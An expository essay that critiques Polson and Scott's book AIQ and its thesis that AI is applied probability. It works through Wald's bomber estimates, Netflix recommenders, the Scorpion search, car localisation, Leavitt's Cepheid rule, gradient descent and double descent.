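# Nick Polson and James Scott's "AIQ" and the claim that AI is applied probability and statistics

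## The book and its claim

*AIQ: How People and Machines Are Smarter Together* (2018) is a popular book about artificial intelligence (AI) by two statisticians, Nick Polson and James Scott. They argue that AI runs on ideas from probability and statistics that people worked out decades or centuries ago, usually for other purposes, and that fast computers and large datasets have since made those ideas powerful. They wrote the book for readers without mathematical training and make their case mostly through stories, with few equations.

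Polson is a professor of econometrics and statistics at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, which he joined in 1991. Scott was an associate professor of statistics at the University of Texas at Austin when the book appeared. Both work in Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses and revises them as evidence comes in. Their background matters a little because the book is partly a claim about which discipline AI belongs to, and their own stands to gain from it.

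Each of the seven chapters pairs a figure from the past with systems in use today:

| Chapter | Figure from the past | Idea | Present-day use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Refugee | Abraham Wald, wartime statistician | Conditional probability | Film recommendations |
| The Candlestick Maker | Henrietta Leavitt, astronomer | Fitting a prediction rule to data | Image recognition |
| The Reverend and the Submarine | Thomas Bayes, minister | Bayes's rule | Self-driving cars |
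| Amazing Grace | Grace Hopper, US Navy programmer | Getting computers to handle language | Digital assistants, translation |
| The Genius at the Royal Mint | Isaac Newton, head of the Mint | How much averages vary | Fraud detection |
| The Lady with the Lamp | Florence Nightingale, nurse | Medical statistics | Hospital early-warning systems |
| The Yankee Clipper | Joe DiMaggio, baseball player | Checking a model's assumptions | Flu forecasts, predictions of reoffending |

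The Newton chapter is typical of the book's method. Sam Kean described it in a Wall Street Journal review, part of which Homren (2018) reprinted in *AI, Newton and the Trial of the Pyx*. The Royal Mint checked its coins by setting aside a few thousand at random and weighing them together, in a ceremony called the Trial of the Pyx. The difficulty was knowing how far off the total could be before it was suspicious, and Newton, unusually for him, did not quite understand the mathematics. The answer is a square-root rule that the book credits to Abraham de Moivre. If the weights of single coins scatter independently around the correct value with a standard deviation of σ, the average weight of n coins scatters with a standard deviation of only σ/√n.

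Suppose, for illustration, that single coins are typically off by 1 percent. The average of 2,500 coins is then typically off by a fiftieth of that, or 0.02 percent. An inspector who lets the batch average be off by 1 percent, as a single coin might be, is allowing fifty times the usual variation, and a dishonest mint could shave a little metal from every coin and still pass. Banks now use the same reasoning to tell odd card spending from ordinary variation. The DiMaggio chapter is the exception to the pattern and consists mostly of warnings about models that rest on bad assumptions, become outdated, or reproduce the bias in their data.

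### Four assertions

The introduction to *AIQ* makes four claims, about how AI works, where its ideas came from, why it arrived when it did, and what an AI system essentially is. A reader can accept some and reject others.

Polson and Scott explain how AI works by contrasting it with ordinary software. A word processor follows instructions that a programmer fixed in advance. An AI algorithm, given a card payment, returns a probability (a 92 percent chance of fraud, in their example) rather than a definite verdict. It also gets its instructions from data. The programmer supplies many past payments, some fraudulent and some honest, and a procedure for finding the patterns that separate them, rather than a description of what fraud looks like. In an interview for Chicago Booth's *New book recounts origins, mechanisms of artificial intelligence* (2018), Polson said that people wrote rules for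 computers to follow from the 1950s to the 1970s, whereas computers now learn the rules from data.

This part of the claim has aged well, but it is incomplete. To decide whether to block a card, a bank needs to know the cost of each kind of mistake as well as the probability of fraud. If wrongly blocking a card costs the bank $5 and missing a fraud costs it $500, the bank should block whenever the probability of fraud is above about 1 percent. Different costs would change that threshold but not the 92 percent probability.

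Polson and Scott write that most of the big ideas in AI are old, "in many cases, centuries old". They say that a minister discovered one of the main ideas behind self-driving cars in the 1750s, and that the key ideas in image classification date to 1805. Their third example, a naval officer who first got a computer to understand English almost 70 years before the book, is old only by the standards of computing. They generalise that wherever one looks in AI, one finds an idea that people have had for a long time.

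That may well be true, but it is a weaker claim than the one it supports. A self-driving car depends on many ideas, and it would be surprising if none were old. To show that *most* of the big ideas are old, Polson and Scott would have to list the new ones too and compare, which they do not attempt in their introduction.

Polson and Scott name three "enablers" to explain why AI arrived only recently although its ideas are old. The first is the speed of computers. In 1951 the UNIVAC, one of the fastest machines of its day, did 2,000 calculations a second, and a fast car, the Alfa Romeo 6C, did 110 miles per hour. Had cars improved as much as computers, Polson and Scott say, today's Alfa Romeo would travel at 8 million times the speed of light. That implies an improvement of about 49 trillion times, or a doubling roughly every 17 months until 2017, which takes the UNIVAC's 2,000 calculations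 a second to about 10^17. The largest supercomputer in the world then ran at that speed, but it used a vast number of processors working side by side, so the comparison reflects both faster chips and the willingness to buy more of them.

The second enabler is data. Polson and Scott put the Library of Congress at 10 terabytes and estimate that Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon collected 120,000 times as much in 2013 alone. The third is cloud computing, which lets people rent computers over the internet and so turned a large fixed cost into a small running one. Their best example of this is Makoto Koike, a Japanese car engineer whose mother spent eight hours a day sorting cucumbers into nine grades. Koike had no experience of AI, but he used free software from Google to build a machine that grades a cucumber from a photograph.

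Cheap computing and free software explain why a cucumber farm could have AI, but they do less to explain why the software could recognise a cucumber. In his interview with Chicago Booth, Polson named only data and hardware. In summing up, Polson and Scott add a fourth ingredient to the three enablers, "above all good ideas". But an idea from 1805 was just as available in 1905. Good ideas can help explain the timing of AI only if some of them were recent, and Polson and Scott play down the recent ones.

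Finally, AIQ asserts that AI is many algorithms chained together to produce "a domain-specific illusion of intelligent behavior". Polson and Scott describe an algorithm as a list of steps so explicit that a computer can follow it, and they say a single algorithm is no smarter than a power drill. In their example, a person asks a Google Home speaker for the best breakfast tacos in Austin. One algorithm turns the sound wave into a digital signal, another turns the signal into the distinct sounds of English, and a third groups those sounds into words. A search engine, itself a long chain of algorithms, looks for an answer. Two more algorithms put the answer into a sentence and speak it. Polson and Scott say that pretty much every AI system has this form.

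This is a clear and useful description of a 2018 voice assistant, but it does not justify the word "illusion". The simplicity of each step does not settle whether the whole is intelligent, just as the simplicity of a nerve cell does not settle whether a brain is. "Domain-specific" is now badly out of date, because the same AI model can draft a contract, write a program and suggest a recipe. Polson and Scott relied on that narrowness when they dismissed fears of machines turning on people, in a passage that Booth's magazine reprinted as *The Robots Are Coming, and That's (Mostly) a Good Thing*.

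Reviewers liked the history and did little to challenge the argument. Kean, in the extract that Homren reprinted, wrote that grounding AI in tried methods "makes it seem less alien", and concluded that computers are simply faster ways to solve familiar problems. That goes further than the book, which gives data as much credit as speed. When the paperback came out in August 2019, VentureBeat recommended it to beginners and called much of it timeless, but judged some of its remarks already outdated. Its example was the book's statement that no evidence showed AI enabling surveillance or tyranny. By then, a good deal was known about China's use of face recognition to track its Uighur population. The same review also said that Apple, Facebook and Google apply Leavitt's own prediction rule, but they share with her the practice of fitting a rule to examples, not the rule itself.

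### The umbrella and the rain

Polson has since restated the claim in technical form, in a textbook with Vadim Sokolov, a systems engineer at George Mason University. In the preface to an online draft, Polson and Sokolov (2023), in *Bayes, AI and Deep Learning*, reduce the difference between old and new AI to an umbrella. Old AI is a rule: if it is raining, take an umbrella. New AI is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of one thing given that another is known. Here it is the probability that a person takes an umbrella, given rain. The usual notation is P(umbrella given rain), and the definition is

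P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

The conditional probability of A given B is the fraction of the occasions when B happens that A happens too. Anyone with a diary can estimate it by counting days.

The point of the example is what happens when somebody sees an umbrella and cannot see the weather. The rule goes from rain to umbrellas and gives no way back, because people also carry umbrellas on dry days. Probabilities can go back, by way of Bayes's rule:

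P(rain given umbrella) = P(umbrella given rain) × P(rain) / P(umbrella).

An example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose it rains on 30 percent of days, and a neighbour carries an umbrella on 80 percent of rainy days and 10 percent of dry ones. In 100 days there are 30 wet days, with 24 umbrellas, and 70 dry days, with 7. Of the 31 umbrella days, 24 are wet, so P(rain given umbrella) is 24/31, or about 0.77. Statisticians call the 0.3 the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the new evidence, and the 0.77 the posterior, its probability afterwards. If the neighbour has no umbrella, the probability of rain falls to 6/69, or about 0.09.

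The result depends heavily on the prior. If the same neighbour, with the same habits, lived in a town where it rains on 5 percent of days, seeing an umbrella would raise the probability of rain to only about 0.30. Inferring rain from an umbrella therefore requires the prior and how often the neighbour carries one on dry days, as well as P(umbrella given rain).

Polson and Sokolov overstate the contrast. They say that the old kind of rule does not allow inference, but a rule without exceptions allows one inference, from no umbrella to no rain. They also say that such a rule cannot be learned from data, but their own textbook has a chapter on tree models, which are if-then rules that a computer learns from data. The real advantage of the probability is that it allows for exceptions, which are common in most of what AI deals with.

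The phrase "AI is applied probability" can refer to conditional probability or to Bayes's rule, which are different. A fraud detector, for example, can use conditional probability without Bayes's rule by estimating P(fraud given payment) directly from past payments, rather than deriving it from P(payment given fraud).

### What the textbook adds

The publisher's catalogue, on the site of its imprint Stenhouse, listed the finished textbook, *Bayes, AI, and Deep Learning* (Polson and Sokolov, 2026), at 818 pages, with publication scheduled for November 17, 2026. The book's description repeats the thesis of *AIQ* almost unchanged, saying that a "single unifying principle" has always powered AI, which is learning from data under uncertainty. It also reuses the submarine search from *AIQ*.

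In August 2026 the economist Jeremy Horpedahl, in Economist Writing Every Day's *Nicholas Polson Has Written Over 200 Academic Papers in 2026 (so far)* (2026), counted 258 working papers that Polson had posted that year, just over 100 of them with Sokolov, and inferred that AI had helped. Li and An (2026) reported in *1个月写104篇论文* ("104 papers in one month") that the papers came down from the repository SSRN after critics questioned them. Sokolov replied that the papers had used AI to varying degrees, often on top of existing notes and drafts. He conceded that the authors had not consistently disclosed this, but rejected the label "fake papers". Polson had not responded by late September. The dispute does not bear on the 2018 book or on the umbrella, which was already in the 2023 draft.

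Polson and Scott tell readers that AI learns its instructions from data, but the index of *AIQ* has no entry for gradient descent, backpropagation or reinforcement learning, which are among the main methods for doing this. The text may still discuss them, though the index is detailed enough to list the Alfa Romeo 6C and a theft of toilet paper in Beijing. Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network, which is a prediction formula with many layers of adjustable numbers. It repeatedly changes the numbers a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Backpropagation calculates that direction by working back through the layers from the error at the end. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to the rewards that follow.

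The textbook by Polson and Sokolov fills much of the gap. Gradient descent and reinforcement learning each get a chapter, though no chapter title mentions backpropagation. Two more chapters cover large language models and AI agents. Large language models are neural networks trained on text to give a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and agents are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. Gradient descent and large language models fit the old thesis, or at least the part about learning from data. Reinforcement learning fits the 2018 account less well, because in that account the programmer supplies the examples and the algorithm finds the pattern. A program that learns from rewards produces its own examples by acting, so its actions determine what data it gets later. Polson was evidently aware of such learning when the first book came out, since he told Chicago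 Booth about a robot that could do a backflip and explained that it takes a billion failures to get there.

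## Conditional probability: bombers, film recommendations, a lost submarine and self-driving cars

Polson and Scott explain conditional probability by pairing a story about wartime bombers with Netflix, and Bayes's rule by pairing a story about a lost submarine with self-driving cars. The similarity between the old and new problems does not show that the modern systems grew out of the old solutions, though a reader could easily come away thinking so.

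The link might be descent, meaning that the later engineers learned the idea from the earlier work through people, papers or code. Two groups can also share mathematics without contact, if they use the same equations for the same purpose. An analogy is looser, because the problems look alike but are solved with different equations. Shared mathematics is enough for Polson and Scott to show that AI's ideas are old, but they need descent to show where a particular system came from.

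### Wald's bombers

Abraham Wald was a Hungarian-born statistician who fled Austria in 1938 and joined the Statistical Research Group, a team at Columbia University that advised the US military during the Second World War. One of the group's tasks was to estimate how vulnerable aircraft were to enemy fire when it could inspect only the planes that had returned.

Suppose 100 planes each take one hit, 50 in the engine and 50 elsewhere. Half of the planes with engine hits get home, and so do 90 percent of the rest. The ground crew finds 25 planes with engine damage and 45 with damage elsewhere, so engine hits are 25/70, or 36 percent, of the damage they see. An officer who puts armour where the returning planes have the most holes will neglect the engine, although a hit there is five times as likely to bring a plane down as a hit elsewhere.

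The officer has confused P(engine hit given return), which is 0.36, with P(return given engine hit), which is 0.5. Bayes's rule gets from one to the other:

P(return given engine hit) = P(engine hit given return) × P(return) / P(engine hit) = 0.357 × 0.7 / 0.5 = 0.5.

The air force can count the first two numbers on the right, but not the third, the share of all hits that land on engines, because it cannot examine the hits on the lost planes. Somebody has to assume a value, for example by supposing that bullets strike evenly over the whole aircraft.

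Wald wrote eight memoranda on the subject in about 1943. The Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a US research organisation, published them as Wald (1980), *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*. CNA (1980) noted that analysts had already applied his methods to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars. Most of the memoranda are about how likely a plane is to survive a given number of hits, wherever they land, which is a simpler question than the one about engines.

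In Wald's first example, 400 planes go out and 380 return. Of those, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. Wald assumed that the 20 missing planes all fell to enemy fire and that a plane survives each hit with the same probability q, however many it has already taken. He then imagined the enemy firing dummy bullets, which would mark the planes without harming them. If real bullets let only a fraction q² of the planes with two hits get home, dividing the number seen with two hits by q² restores the missing ones. Since 80 of the 400 planes took at least one hit, the restored groups must add up to 20 percent of the fleet:

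0.08/q + 0.05/q² + 0.01/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20.

The solution is q = 0.851, so a single hit brings down a plane about 15 percent of the time. Wald could estimate that about 12 of the 20 lost planes fell to their first hit, without having seen any of them. In his second example, 70 percent of the planes take hits instead of 20 percent, yet q is almost the same, at 0.87. He remarked that the chance of being hit has nothing to do with the chance of going down after a hit, which is a clear use of conditional probability. In his next memorandum, he let each hit weaken the plane, but this meant he could give only limits on the probabilities instead of a single answer.

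The story that made Wald famous is quite different. In the popular version, the military was about to armour the fuselage, where the returning planes had most of their holes, until Wald told them to armour the engines. Polson and Scott tell this version in their first chapter, which Macmillan published online as *The Refugee*, but say it "has little basis in fact".

In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, the mathematician Bill Casselman reviewed the evidence. He found the memoranda, only one of which deals with separate parts of the plane, and two vague passages about aircraft vulnerability in a memoir by the group's director, W. Allen Wallis. Neither passage mentions Wald, and the memoranda contain no advice for the military. Casselman later wrote in a postscript that his indignation had been overblown, because the statistician Stephen Stigler had pointed him to another note in which Wallis recalled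 that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes. Wald assumed that hits fell evenly and worked out how to estimate the vulnerability of each part.

That is a colleague's recollection from 1980, but it supports the core of the legend, and "little basis in fact" now looks too harsh. The confrontation with the officers, the advice about engines and any effect on the planes remain undocumented. The same is true of the well-known picture of an aircraft covered in red dots, which Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, traced to Cameron Moll, a conference speaker who put fictitious dots on the outline of a commercial aircraft in about 2005.

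Polson and Scott give the story their own undocumented ending, crediting Wald with saving "the lives of an untold number of Allied bomber crews" and with building a "recommender system" that made personalised suggestions for different kinds of plane. Wald estimated how dangerous hits were, but if anyone turned those estimates into recommendations, it was someone else.

### Filling in missing ratings

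When Netflix rented DVDs by post, it asked subscribers to rate films from one to five stars and used the ratings to suggest others. It offered $1 million to the first team that could predict ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. A team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won in 2009 with an improvement of 10.06 percent. A rival team had the same score but submitted its entry about 20 minutes later.

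Polson and Scott say that conditional probability is the only key concept readers need to understand such systems. For example, Netflix might want to know how likely a subscriber who liked *Sherlock* is to enjoy *The Imitation Game*. When thousands of people have rated both, it can answer by counting. But it can't do this if it wants to use everything it knows about a subscriber who has rated 200 films, because probably nobody else has rated the same 200 in the same way. Netflix then needs a method for estimating the conditional probability, which the concept itself doesn't provide.

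The contestants' most influential answer was matrix factorisation. It starts from a grid with a row for each subscriber and a column for each film, in which almost every cell is empty. It then gives each subscriber and each film a short list of numbers, called latent features, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists together, feature by feature:

predicted rating = average rating + u₁f₁ + u₂f₂ + ...

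Here the u's describe the subscriber and the f's describe the film. If the average rating is 3.6, a subscriber's features are 0.9 and −0.6, and a film's features are 1.0 and −0.2, the predicted rating is 3.6 + 0.90 + 0.12, or about 4.6 stars. For a film with the features −0.5 and 1.0, the same subscriber's predicted rating is 3.6 − 0.45 − 0.60, or about 2.6 stars.

Nobody tells the computer what the features mean. It finds the numbers that best fit the known ratings, and a person who looks at them afterwards may notice that the first feature seems to separate grim dramas from light comedies. With 1,000 subscribers, 500 films and 20 features, the computer needs only 30,000 numbers to fill a grid of 500,000 ratings. The method works because it uses so few numbers. Each subscriber's features must fit all of that person's ratings, and each film's must fit the ratings of everyone who rated it,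 so ratings by people with similar tastes help to predict one another.

Wald faced a similar problem, since he too had to infer missing data from the data he had. But the planes he couldn't examine were missing because of the damage he wanted to measure, and his method corrects for that. Basic matrix factorisation is open to the error he was trying to avoid, because it treats the known ratings as a fair guide to the missing ones, even though people mostly watch films they expect to like.

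The link between Wald and the Netflix Prize is therefore an analogy. Both problems involve conditional probabilities, but so does almost any prediction from data, and matrix factorisation does not use Wald's survival equation.

Netflix does have a problem closer to Wald's. People tend to watch what the home page shows them, so viewing records reflect both what they like and what Netflix chose to show them. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two using the records of two million Netflix users. Their model adds a bonus for being recommended to how much the viewer would have wanted a title anyway. They checked its predictions against an experiment that randomly changed what people saw.

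They also used the model to estimate that going back to matrix factorisation, Netflix's method about ten years earlier, would reduce viewing by 4 percent, while recommending whatever is most popular would reduce it by 12 percent. If the model is right, the old method would still provide about two thirds of the viewing Netflix gains by going beyond popularity, though what people watch would be considerably less varied.

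Netflix's current system is much more elaborate. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking model with thousands of inputs designed by engineers, and a possible replacement built on a large language model. The replacement, also called GenRec, takes a member's viewing history as text and condenses it into a list of numbers. It combines that list with a learned list for each title, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities across the whole catalogue. In a four-week test on about 10 percent of Netflix's traffic, the main measure of success rose by 0.006 percent, a tiny but statistically significant gain, even though the last stage of GenRec's training had used about a fortieth as many labelled examples as the existing model.

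Netflix still uses latent features. GenRec learns a list of numbers for every title, as matrix factorisation did, but a neural network now computes each member's list from their viewing history. Netflix also keeps a central store of such lists for titles, games and member profiles. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) describes this store as the common backbone of several other systems.

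GenRec fits the book's slogan better than the prize-winning methods did in one respect, because it gives each title a probability, given the member's history, whereas matrix factorisation predicts a number of stars. But in training, Netflix gives more weight to the kinds of viewing that seem to bring people back to the service, and adjusts the balance between films, games and live events to suit the business, so the result is not a plain estimate of what the member will watch next.

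### The search for the Scorpion

The nuclear submarine USS *Scorpion* disappeared in May 1968. The analysts who helped search for it used Bayes's rule repeatedly, and a small example shows how.

A search team divides the seabed into three cells and gives them prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of containing the wreck. It searches the first cell with equipment that would detect a wreck there 80 percent of the time, and finds nothing. The probability of finding nothing is 0.2 if the wreck is in the first cell and 1 if it is anywhere else.

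| Cell | Prior | P(finding nothing given wreck in this cell) | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The products add up to 0.6, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior probabilities. The team should search the second cell next. If an equally good search there also fails, the probabilities become 0.28, 0.17 and 0.56, and the third cell becomes the best place to look. No cell's probability falls to zero, so the team may eventually return to the first.

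The real search worked much the same way. According to INFORMS (2017), the professional society for operations research, John Craven led the analysis. He and a retired submarine captain, Frank Andrews, described ways the *Scorpion* might have been lost, and the mathematician Henry Richardson had the job of turning these scenarios into a map of probabilities.

Richardson and Stone (1971), in *Operations analysis during the underwater search for Scorpion*, report that the analysts used nine scenarios, each weighted by its credibility. Random simulation turned these into a prior for every cell of a grid. During the search, the analysts kept updating the probability that the work so far would have detected the wreck in each cell if it were there, and they used the updated map to recommend where to look next. They measured overall progress by weighting those detection probabilities by the priors.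 In the three-cell example, this gives 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40, after the first search and 0.64 after the second.

Polson and Scott are right that the search used Bayes's rule, which helped to direct the ships. But the wreck was found within 260 yards of the cell that had the highest probability before the search began. That prior probability was based on scenarios and weights that Richardson and Stone say other people supplied. We cannot tell from a single success how much of the prior's accuracy was due to good judgement and how much to luck.

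### Locating a car

Unlike a wreck, a car moves. The people who had searched for the *Scorpion* soon had to deal with moving targets too, and in this case the later work did descend from the earlier. Search theory began in a US Navy group that hunted submarines in the Second World War (*The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, 2026). Gurley and Stone (2016) place the *Scorpion* search in the same tradition.

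In 1970, Richardson, Stone and colleagues began work on a system that helped the US Coast Guard find people adrift at sea, and from 1972 the Navy used a related one to look for Soviet submarines (*Early maritime applications of particle filtering*, 2003). The computer kept a large collection of imaginary boats, each with a position and a weight representing its probability. It moved each one according to the winds and currents, with some randomness because nobody knew these exactly. When a search failed, it reduced the weights of the imaginary boats in the area the aircraft had covered. The real boat was probably where the most weight remained.

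A car can find its position on a map with the same two steps. First it predicts where it has moved, from sensors such as those on its wheels, and then it corrects the prediction with what its laser scanner detects. In symbols, with x for the car's position now and x′ for its position a moment ago:

predicted P(x) = sum over all x′ of P(x given x′) × P(x′)

P(x given reading) = P(reading given x) × predicted P(x) / P(reading)

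The second line is Bayes's rule, with the prediction as the prior. For example, a road is divided into four stretches, with a signpost beside the third. At first the car is in stretch 1 with probability 0.7 and stretch 2 with probability 0.3. It then tries to move forward one stretch. It succeeds with probability 0.8, stays put with probability 0.1 and moves two stretches with probability 0.1. The laser then detects a post. It does this with probability 0.9 when the car is beside the signpost, and mistakenly with probability 0.1 when the car is elsewhere.

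| Stretch | At first | After the movement | After the laser reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| 3 (signpost) | 0 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Based on the movement alone, stretch 2 is the most likely, but the laser reading shifts most of the probability to stretch 3. The car repeats this cycle as it drives, using each posterior to make its next prediction.

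This pairing is much stronger than the one between Wald and Netflix, because the car and the submarine search use the same mathematics, based on Bayes's rule. The Coast Guard system is a closer match for the car, since the search for a motionless wreck needed only the correction step. But the similarity doesn't show that the car's method came from either. Richardson and colleagues point out that, when the motion and the measurements follow certain simple rules, the calculation reduces to the Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking and navigation. Rudolf Kalman published it in 1960, eight years before the *Scorpion* sank, so engineers who wanted to track a moving vehicle could get the same mathematics without knowing anything about submarine searches.

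Bayes's rule is also only part of the method. It corrects predictions, but making them requires a mathematical model of how things move, and doing both for realistic problems takes a computer. The Navy's system for the Mediterranean, begun in 1976, ran on a machine with about 64 kilobytes of memory for both the operating system and the program. That history supports the book's view that some good ideas became practical only with faster computers, though the Navy was using this one decades before Google had a self-driving car.

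Besides locating itself, a self-driving car must recognize that the shape ahead is a cyclist, judge whether she is about to turn, and decide when to brake. In current cars, trained neural networks do most of this. Designs also differ in how much, if at all, they need the predict-and-correct cycle. A car that follows a detailed stored map must keep estimating its position on that map, but a car whose neural network turns camera images directly into steering may never compute a map position. Polson and Scott's description of Bayes's rule as "one of the main ideas" behind self-driving cars fits the first design much better than the second.

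## Prediction rules: Leavitt's stars and image recognition

In *AIQ*, Polson and Scott use "prediction rule" to mean a formula, learned from examples, that turns an input into a predicted output. The neural networks that recognise cyclists in a self-driving car are prediction rules in this sense. Their historical example is the astronomer Henrietta Leavitt's rule, which predicts how bright a star is from one input, the time the star takes to brighten and fade.

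### Leavitt's line

Leavitt measured stars on photographic plates at the Harvard College Observatory. Some stars, now called Cepheids, brighten and fade in a regular cycle. In 1908 she remarked that the brighter ones in the Small Magellanic Cloud, a galaxy near our own, had longer cycles, but she had periods for only 16 and thought that too few for a general conclusion. By 1912 she had 25, and *Periods of 25 Variable Stars in the Small Magellanic Cloud* (Leavitt and Pickering, 1912) reported the result. Edward Pickering ran the observatory, but Majaess (2026), in *Henrietta Leavitt's classical Cepheid relation*, points out that the paper opens with a statement that it "has been prepared by Miss Leavitt".

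The stars are all at nearly the same distance from Earth, so one that looks brighter really is brighter. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, where a lower number means a brighter star and a difference of one magnitude is a factor of about 2.5. In a passage reprinted on Quotewise's *Henrietta Swan Leavitt*, she wrote that the logarithm of the period rises by about 0.48 for each magnitude of brightness. Turned round, a star with ten times the period is brighter by 1/0.48, or about 2.1 magnitudes. *Models + Data*, an astronomy course notebook, fits a line to her 25 stars, taking each star's magnitude as the midpoint between its brightest and faintest:

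magnitude = 16.2 − 2.03 × log₁₀(period in days).

Her star 818 has a period of 10.336 days, whose logarithm is 1.014. The line predicts a magnitude of 16.2 − 2.06 = 14.14, and she measured 14.15. Star 818 helped to determine the line, so this is not a strict test, though removing one star from the middle of the range would hardly move it. Other stars fit less well:

| Star | Period (days) | Measured magnitude | Predicted | Error | Error squared |
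|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 842 | 4.29 | 15.35 | 14.92 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 818 | 10.34 | 14.15 | 14.14 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1365 | 12.42 | 14.30 | 13.98 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 824 | 65.80 | 12.10 | 12.51 | −0.41 | 0.17 |

The last column is what the method of least squares adds up. If m is a star's measured magnitude and x the logarithm of its period, the method chooses the intercept a and the slope b that minimise

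sum over all stars of (m − a − bx)².

For a straight line, algebra gives the answer directly. The slope is the sum of (x − mean x)(m − mean m) divided by the sum of (x − mean x)², and the intercept is the value that makes the line pass through (mean x, mean m). Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares in 1805 as a way to calculate the orbits of comets.

Leavitt may not have used least squares here. She wrote that a straight line "can readily be drawn" among the points, which suggests that she used a ruler rather than a calculation. She also had to choose what to plot, which least squares does not determine. When she plotted magnitude against the period itself, she got curves, and she got straight lines only after replacing the period with its logarithm.

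Astronomers could use her rule to measure distances in space. If two Cepheids have the same period but one looks 100 times fainter, it is ten times as far away. Edwin Hubble used this in 1924 to show that the Andromeda nebula lies outside the Milky Way. But he mixed up different types of Cepheid, which don't all fit the same rule, and modern distances to the galaxies he measured are about seven times larger than his, according to *The Legacy of Henrietta Leavitt* (Breuval, Huang and Riess, 2025).

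Breuval and colleagues also re-examined Leavitt's original 25 stars. Her periods were excellent, but the stars scatter around her line by about 0.22 magnitudes, or 22 percent in brightness. Her slope is also too shallow; in blue light it should be about −2.55. They blame photographic plates that compressed the range of brightness, and neighbouring stars that made the faintest Cepheids look brighter than they were. Least squares reproduces errors of this kind because it uses only the measurements.

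Some of the scatter around Leavitt's line is real. Majaess found that stars above or below her line tend to be on the same side in modern measurements, with a correlation of about 0.76. Breuval and colleagues halved the scatter by using modern measurements in two colours, allowing for where each star is in the cloud, and leaving out stars far from its centre. Period alone therefore cannot predict brightness perfectly, and a rule with more inputs does better.

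### From a line to a network

An image classifier has far more inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and the output is a probability for each possible label, such as "cat" or "bicycle". Researchers fit the classifier the same way they fit the line, by collecting examples with known answers, defining a measure of error, and choosing the parameters that make the error small.

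Engineers usually measure a network's error as minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label, rather than as a squared difference. If the photograph shows a cat and the network gave "cat" a probability of 0.9, the error is 0.11. If it gave 0.1, the error is 2.3. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, sets out how closely the two measures are related. If measurement errors follow the bell curve, squared error is also minus the logarithm of a probability, apart from constants. Minimising either one means choosing the parameters under which the examples were most probable. This is better evidence for the book's claim that AI is applied probability than the resemblance between a line and a network.

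The network adds layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by its parameters, adds up the results, and typically replaces any negative total with zero. Without that last step, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. Leavitt made the choice to switch to logarithms herself, whereas training finds which combinations of pixels are worth calculating, along with everything else in the network. Wilson thinks people exaggerate how unusual neural networks are, but he counts this "representation learning" among their relatively distinctive features.

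No formula gives the best parameters of such a network, so engineers use gradient descent. At each step, every parameter moves against its slope, which is how steeply the error rises as that parameter increases:

new value = old value − step size × slope.

If a model has one parameter, w, and its error is (w − 3)², the slope of the error is 2(w − 3). Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the first slope is −6 and w moves to 0.6. The next two steps take it to 1.08 and about 1.46, and it keeps approaching 3, where the error is zero. Real training does the same for all parameters at once, usually estimating the slopes from a small random batch of examples.

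Polson and Scott date the key ideas of image classification to 1805. That date is right for fitting a rule by minimising its errors, but much too early for the layers and training methods that let a network tell a cat from a bicycle. Augustin-Louis Cauchy proposed gradient descent in 1847, but backpropagation, which makes the slopes used in gradient descent quick to calculate in a network with many layers, became widely known only in 1986.

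### More parameters than examples

Leavitt's line has two parameters, fitted to 25 examples. Google's Inception, the image network that Polson and Scott use as an example, has several million parameters, and engineers usually trained it on about 1.2 million photographs. Statisticians have long warned against having more parameters than examples. A polynomial with 25 coefficients could pass exactly through all of Leavitt's points, but it would swing between them and predict the next star badly. This is called overfitting, and it happens when a rule fits the accidents of the examples as well as the pattern.

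If such networks should fail according to classical statistics, it is hard to maintain that they are classical statistics on faster computers. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) describes the problem. Classical theory limits how much worse a rule can do on new cases than on the cases used to fit it, and the limit depends on how flexible the whole family of rules is. Researchers found that ordinary image networks can fit even randomly assigned labels on photographs. The theory gives no useful guarantee for a family of rules that flexible. Yet the same networks, trained on the true labels, predict the labels of new photographs well.

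Polson answers this in *Bayesian Double Descent* (Polson and Sokolov, 2025). He and Sokolov took 20 points from the curve sin(5x) between x = −1 and x = 1, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and fitted polynomials of every degree from 1 to 50. A straight line was too simple. Degree 5 was the best by classical standards, following the curve without fitting the noise. Near degree 20, where there are about as many coefficients as points, the polynomial passed through every point but swung widely between them, and its error on new data was the largest. Beyond degree 30 the error fell again, and statisticians call this second fall double descent.

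It happens because infinitely many polynomials fit perfectly when there are more coefficients than points. Polson and Sokolov's method picks the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. For example, if two coefficients had to add up to 2, it would pick 1 and 1 over 100 and −98. At degree 20 there is almost no choice, so the coefficients have to take whatever values fit the noise, but at degree 50 the method can choose among many perfect fits and find a smoother curve.

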